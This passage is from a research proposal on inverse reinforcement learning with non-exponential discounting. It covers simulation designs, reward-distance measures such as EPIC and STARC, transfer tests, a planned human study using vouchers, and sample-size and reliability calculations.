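|---|---|
| Softmax choice, γ = 0.5 | Fixed at the truth, free γ |
| Softmax choice, γ = 0.95 | The same, and fixed at 0.95 |
| Three demonstrators with γ of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 | Fixed at the truth, free γ for each |
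| Hyperbolic, naive or sophisticated | Hyperbolic, if it assumes the right type |
| γ = 0.95 with occasional random actions | Free choice noise |
| γ = 0.95 with a dislike of waiting that the features omit | None |

The last demonstrator is the most important, because inference with a free γ can misattribute a dislike of waiting to impatience. The hyperbolic demonstrators have no true γ, so the arm fixed at the truth should use their true discount curve instead.

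Experiments with hyperbolic demonstrators also need tasks that end after a set number of steps, and those with sophisticated demonstrators need a rule for choosing between equally valued actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* shows that when a sophisticated demonstrator is indifferent between actions, it can have several consistent plans that assign different values to the same action. The paper resolves this ambiguity by having the demonstrator choose equally valued actions with equal probability.

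The researcher should repeat every combination with 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 10,000 observed choices, and once with the exact policy. If a method fails with the exact policy, more data won't help. Comparing the results from each sample size with those from the exact policy shows how much of the error comes from sampling.

Sampling error can be serious even when the model is right. Skalse and Abate prove that under softmax choice, two policies can be arbitrarily similar while the rewards behind them rank policies in nearly opposite orders. In the simplest case, a demonstrator with very weak preferences chooses almost at random, and so does one with the opposite preferences. The proof also covers rewards of a fixed overall size, so ruling out weak preferences doesn't remove the problem. This is a worst-case result, but a recovery test can measure how often the problem arises. The researcher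 should draw several hundred true rewards at random and report the whole distribution of errors, including the share above a threshold chosen in advance.

### Scoring the discount factor and the fit

A small error in γ can mean a large error in the effective horizon. For example, estimating γ as 0.95 when the true value is 0.99 shortens the horizon from 100 steps to 20. The researcher should therefore report the error in both γ and the horizon. They should also check how often a 95% confidence interval contains the true γ.

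The best measure of fit is the average log-probability that the model assigns to new choices, with each choice weighted equally. In a simulation, the researcher can subtract this score from that of the demonstrator's true policy, so a gap of zero means that the model predicts as well as the true policy. A smaller gap does not by itself show that the inferred γ or reward is more accurate, because a γ below the true one can improve imitation.

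### Distances between rewards

A measure of the error in the reward should ignore changes that never affect behaviour, such as doubling all the rewards. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure called EPIC. It replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

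where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and a randomly drawn action A. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping at this γ become identical. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a set of transitions that the researcher chooses. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The set of transitions used to compare rewards has to be broad. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one except near a place that agents rarely visit. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was almost zero when measured on an expert's moves, but 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random moves. Agents trained on this reward did badly.

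EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, which is useful when they are unknown. But this also means it can penalise harmless differences. Skalse and Abate note that moving reward between an action's possible outcomes can produce an EPIC distance close to 1, even if the action's expected reward stays the same.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced a family of distances that remove this difference as well. One version takes a fixed policy, such as choosing at random, and calculates its value V in every state. It replaces the reward of each action with

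expected R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γ × expected V(s′),

which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. It then scales each adjusted reward function to length 1 and measures the distance between the two. Halving the result, as Skalse and Abate do, gives a number from 0 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well such distances correlate with regret, the value an agent loses by optimising one reward instead of another. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in random 32-state environments, the correlation was 0.856 for this version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. STARC was less reliable in a continuous robot-arm task, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. The distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it should be 0, but the estimate was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. This is another reason to start with small environments, where researchers can calculate the distance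 exactly.

Both measures use a single γ, and the choice of γ can change their results. Suppose the analyst in the delay example fixes γ at 0.9 and infers S = 7.00 and L = 8.82, the least-squares fit given earlier. If each delay has its own starting state, the STARC distance depends only on the differences in value between waiting for L and taking S.

| γ used for the comparison | Gaps under the true reward, delays 1 to 3 | Gaps under the inferred reward | Distance |
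|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both rewards | 1.0, 0.0, −0.5 | −2.6, −4.8, −5.9 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 for both rewards | 2.6, 2.2, 1.9 | 0.9, 0.1, −0.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 for the true reward, 0.9 for the inferred one | 1.0, 0.0, −0.5 | 0.9, 0.1, −0.6 | 0.08 |

The two rewards are almost unrelated at the demonstrator's true γ. With this formula, unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, although Skalse and Abate give about 0.5. The third comparison pairs each reward with its own γ, so it measures similarity of behaviour, and by that standard the inference looks excellent. The researcher should therefore calculate the reward distance at the demonstrator's true γ and at any other γ that an agent will use with the inferred reward.

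### Planning in a changed environment

A transfer test has to change the environment in a way that exposes errors in the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. An agent with this reward correctly goes to A when A is available, but otherwise goes to C, the worst option. In the simulation, the researcher could remove the most popular goal, change the delays or make moves less reliable.

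The experiments should also train a new agent from scratch on the inferred reward. Gleave and colleagues tested adversarial IRL in a maze where an agent trained on the true reward scored −5.19 on average. The policy trained alongside the inferred reward did about as well, scoring −5.05, but a new agent trained on that same reward scored −30.7. When the researchers moved a wall, new agents scored −29.0 with the inferred reward and −6.59 with the true one.

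Training also adds noise. When the wall was moved, agents trained on a reward inferred from comparisons between trajectories scored −5.04, better than agents trained on the true reward. Calculating the best policy exactly, instead of training agents, avoids this noise.

The loss is the value of the best policy minus the value of the agent's policy, both measured by the true reward. Dividing this loss by the difference in value between the best and worst policies, as Skalse and colleagues do in their regret bounds, avoids the negative denominators that can occur in Yao, Pan and colleagues' scores.

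### Is impatience a preference or a bias?

To calculate the transfer loss, the researcher also needs a γ for measuring value. This should be the demonstrator's own γ if impatience is part of what the demonstrator wants, and a higher γ if impatience is a bias. Suppose that in the new environment, L arrives after five steps, and the agent again plans with S = 7.00 and L = 8.82.

| How the researcher treats impatience | True value of S | True value of L | Best choice | Agent's choice | Loss |
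|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a preference, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 | S | S | 0 |
| As a bias, corrected to γ = 0.95 | 1 | 3.10 | L | S | 2.10 |

The agent uses the same γ as the researcher in each case. With the inferred reward, it passes the first test perfectly but fails the second, losing two thirds of the available value. An agent with the true reward would choose correctly in both.

The case for treating impatience as a preference is strongest when the demonstrator discounts exponentially. Its later choices never conflict with its plans, so its behaviour shows no sign of a mistake it would want corrected. Someone who spends a bonus immediately may need the money now or may care more about this year than next. An assistant that saved the bonus anyway would be imposing its designer's view of how to live.

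Preference reversals support the opposite view. A person who joins a gym to exercise and then stays at home has failed to do what they planned. Some people arrange automatic transfers into savings or avoid keeping sweets in the house, which suggests that they want to guard against their own later impatience. Helping such people act on their earlier plans could then be closer to what they want than copying their behaviour.

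It isn't obvious that a person's earlier judgement about exercising should override their later one, because the later self has to do the exercise and may have a better idea of how unpleasant it is. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* makes this point formally. If preferences change over time, there is no longer a single sense in which one policy is better than another.

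A low γ can also reflect a risk of interruption rather than a preference or a bias. In that case, the researcher should replace it with a γ that reflects the risk in the new environment.

Choices alone can't show whether impatience is a preference or a bias, so the researcher should choose the standards in advance and report the loss under each. If impatience counts as a preference, the agent needs both the right reward and the right γ. If it counts as a bias, the agent discards the inferred γ, but the inferred reward then has to work at a discount factor the demonstrator never used, where potential shaping no longer cancels out.

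### A study with people

Researchers can't set a participant's true reward, but they can measure it separately and withhold the measurement from the models. The study could use about ten rewards, such as vouchers for meals, films and books, and run in four stages.

First, participants state the most they would pay for each voucher if they received it that day. A computer then draws a price at random, and the participant buys the voucher at that price if it is no higher than their stated maximum, so misstating a voucher's value can only hurt them. The stated maximums involve no delay, so they measure the rewards without any assumption about discounting.

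Next, participants make sequential choices in which each step lasts a day. They can take a small voucher today or start a route to a better one that arrives after one, two, four or eight days. Some routes include a second decision along the way, to test whether participants stick to their plans. Other choices delay both vouchers equally, to test for preference reversals. The computer picks one route at random for each participant and delivers the outcome on the correct day.

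The experiment should use real days because, if participants played a half-hour game and collected all their money at the end, a longer wait inside the game wouldn't delay the money. A fitted γ might then measure boredom or a mistaken strategy. With waits of several days, participants can do other things in the meantime, which makes it more plausible that waiting itself has no reward or penalty. They might still doubt that a later voucher will arrive, as households may have doubted the Flemish government's subsidies. The researcher should send every voucher in the same way, including those due today, and ask participants how likely they think each is to arrive.

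In the third stage, participants complete a standard delay-discounting task with the same vouchers, and repeat it some weeks later. In the final stage, they face a new set of routes with different delays and without the most popular voucher. The researcher fits all the models to the second stage only, and records the models' predictions before the final stage begins.

Better predictions in the final stage wouldn't be enough to show that the inferred rewards are better, because an error in γ can still compensate for an error in the reward. The researcher should therefore also compare the inferred rewards with the stated prices. The researcher could also ask participants which plans they would want help keeping. Their answers could inform the choice between the two standards for impatience, though they would depend on when the researcher asked.

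### How many choices?

In the delay example, the estimate of γ is the change in log-odds between delays 2 and 3 divided by the change between delays 1 and 2. If the estimated log-odds at the three delays are wrong by small amounts e₁, e₂ and e₃, the estimate is wrong by about

−0.5e₁ + 1.5e₂ − e₃.

With n choices at each delay, the variance of the estimated log-odds is roughly 1/[np(1 − p)], where p is the probability of waiting. The three variances are therefore about 5.1/n, 4.0/n and 4.3/n. Multiplying them by the squares of 0.5, 1.5 and 1, respectively, and adding the results gives about 14.5/n, so the standard error of γ is about 3.8/√n.

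The same method gives the precision of other designs. In the third design in the table, the analyst knows from the stated prices that L is worth four times S, but still has to estimate the choice noise.

| Design | Standard error of γ, 100 choices per delay | Standard error, 1,000 per delay | Choices per delay for a 95% interval of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays 1, 2 and 3 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 5,600 |
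| Delays 1, 2 and 8 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 700 |
| Delays 1, 2 and 3, with L/S known | 0.03 | 0.01 | 45 |

A researcher would learn almost nothing about a participant's γ from 300 choices, 100 at each of the three short delays. By the same approximation, about a fifth of the estimates would fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Replacing the longest delay with an eight-step delay reduces the number of choices needed by a factor of eight.

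The reward estimates are no better. With 100 choices at each short delay, the estimated ratio of L to S would typically be wrong by a factor of about 4. Fixing γ at 0.9 gives a ratio of 1.26 when the true ratio is 4, which is wrong by a factor of about 3. So even if a free γ is the right model, it could fail to give better reward estimates for individual participants. With delays of 1, 2 and 8, the typical error falls to a factor of about 1.5, which is small enough to make the comparison informative.

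Knowing the relative prices helps far more than a longer delay does, but the analyst can't use a price to fit the model and then count agreement with that price as a success. The analyst could instead fit the models using the prices of half the vouchers and score them on the other half. The main analysis should still withhold all the prices, because an analyst of ordinary behaviour wouldn't have them.

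Pooling participants also helps. With 50 people making 100 choices at each short delay, the standard error of their average γ would be about 0.06 if individual values had a standard deviation of 0.15. That could show that people are less patient on average than a conventional γ implies, but not which participants are more patient than others.

These figures all assume softmax choice, exponential discounting and a γ near 0.5. Before recruiting anyone, the researcher should simulate the full study, also using less convenient values.

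### How reliable is a separate measure of discounting?

A separate discounting task is a useful check on γ only if people give similar answers when they repeat it. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* tested people in three sessions about four days apart and found a reliability of at least 0.7 (1 means perfect consistency). It also cites Kirby's results of 0.77 over five weeks and 0.71 over a year. A review, *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, considers the one-year figure comparable to the stability of personality traits and reports that discounting of food is also stable over several weeks.

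Other results are lower. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* found correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 between pairs of sessions. *The Cards and Lottery Task* gives a range of 0.50 to 0.89 for earlier studies that retested people within three weeks.

The choice of discounting measure also matters. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, 97 people completed three measures in two phases. The correlation table gives correlations between phases of 0.51 for an established questionnaire, 0.71 for a new measure based on selecting times, and 0.42 for a new measure based on selecting amounts of money. The text gives 0.66 and 0.41 for the two new measures, but the table lists those figures as correlations between different measures within one phase.

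Suppose the separate task has a reliability of 0.6. Measurement error would then limit the expected correlation between the two estimates, even if each person's true discount factor γ were exactly the same in both tasks.

| Sequential task, 100 choices per delay | Reliability of its estimate of γ | Expected correlation with the separate task | People needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays 1, 2 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 95 |
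| Delays 1, 2 and 8 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 22 |

The last column assumes an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.3 would be a good result for the first design but a disappointing one for the second. Participants should therefore repeat the separate task so that the researcher can estimate its reliability in the same people.

Using the same vouchers in both tasks also avoids the question of whether people discount different rewards at similar rates. *Distinct delay discounting patterns in anorexia nervosa* reports an agreement of 0.76 between the discounting of money and of exercise, but finds no correlation between the two tasks. Those results are hard to reconcile, so the study gives little reason to assume that a person's γ for money applies to anything else.

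### Possible outcomes

The first seven outcomes in the table come from the simulation and the last three from the human study.

| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A free γ improves held-out fit, γ, reward distance and transfer, and beats both the fixed values and the noise control | Estimating γ recovers preferences better in environments and demonstrators like these |
| A free γ improves fit, but the reward is no closer to the truth | The extra flexibility helps prediction only |
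| The noise control improves the reward as much as a free γ does | The benefit doesn't depend on modelling patience |
| γ is accurate, but the reward is no better | The method can measure patience, but the reward is still ambiguous or the fixed γ was already good enough |
| The reward improves, but held-out fit doesn't | Fit is the wrong test, because a wrong γ and a wrong reward can predict equally well together |
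| Fixing γ at the truth is no better than fixing it at 0.95 | Estimating γ has little to offer in this environment |
| A free γ helps only when demonstrators discount exponentially | The analyst needs evidence about the shape of discounting before trusting the inferred reward |
| People's inferred rewards match their stated prices better, and predictions improve on the new routes | The improvement extends to real preferences, at least for rewards like the vouchers |
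| Predictions improve on the new routes, but the match with prices doesn't | The reward and γ work well together, but the reward may be wrong on its own |
| The inferred γ doesn't track the separate task, although both measures are reliable | The inferred γ reflects something other than general patience, such as a dislike of waiting or a habit |
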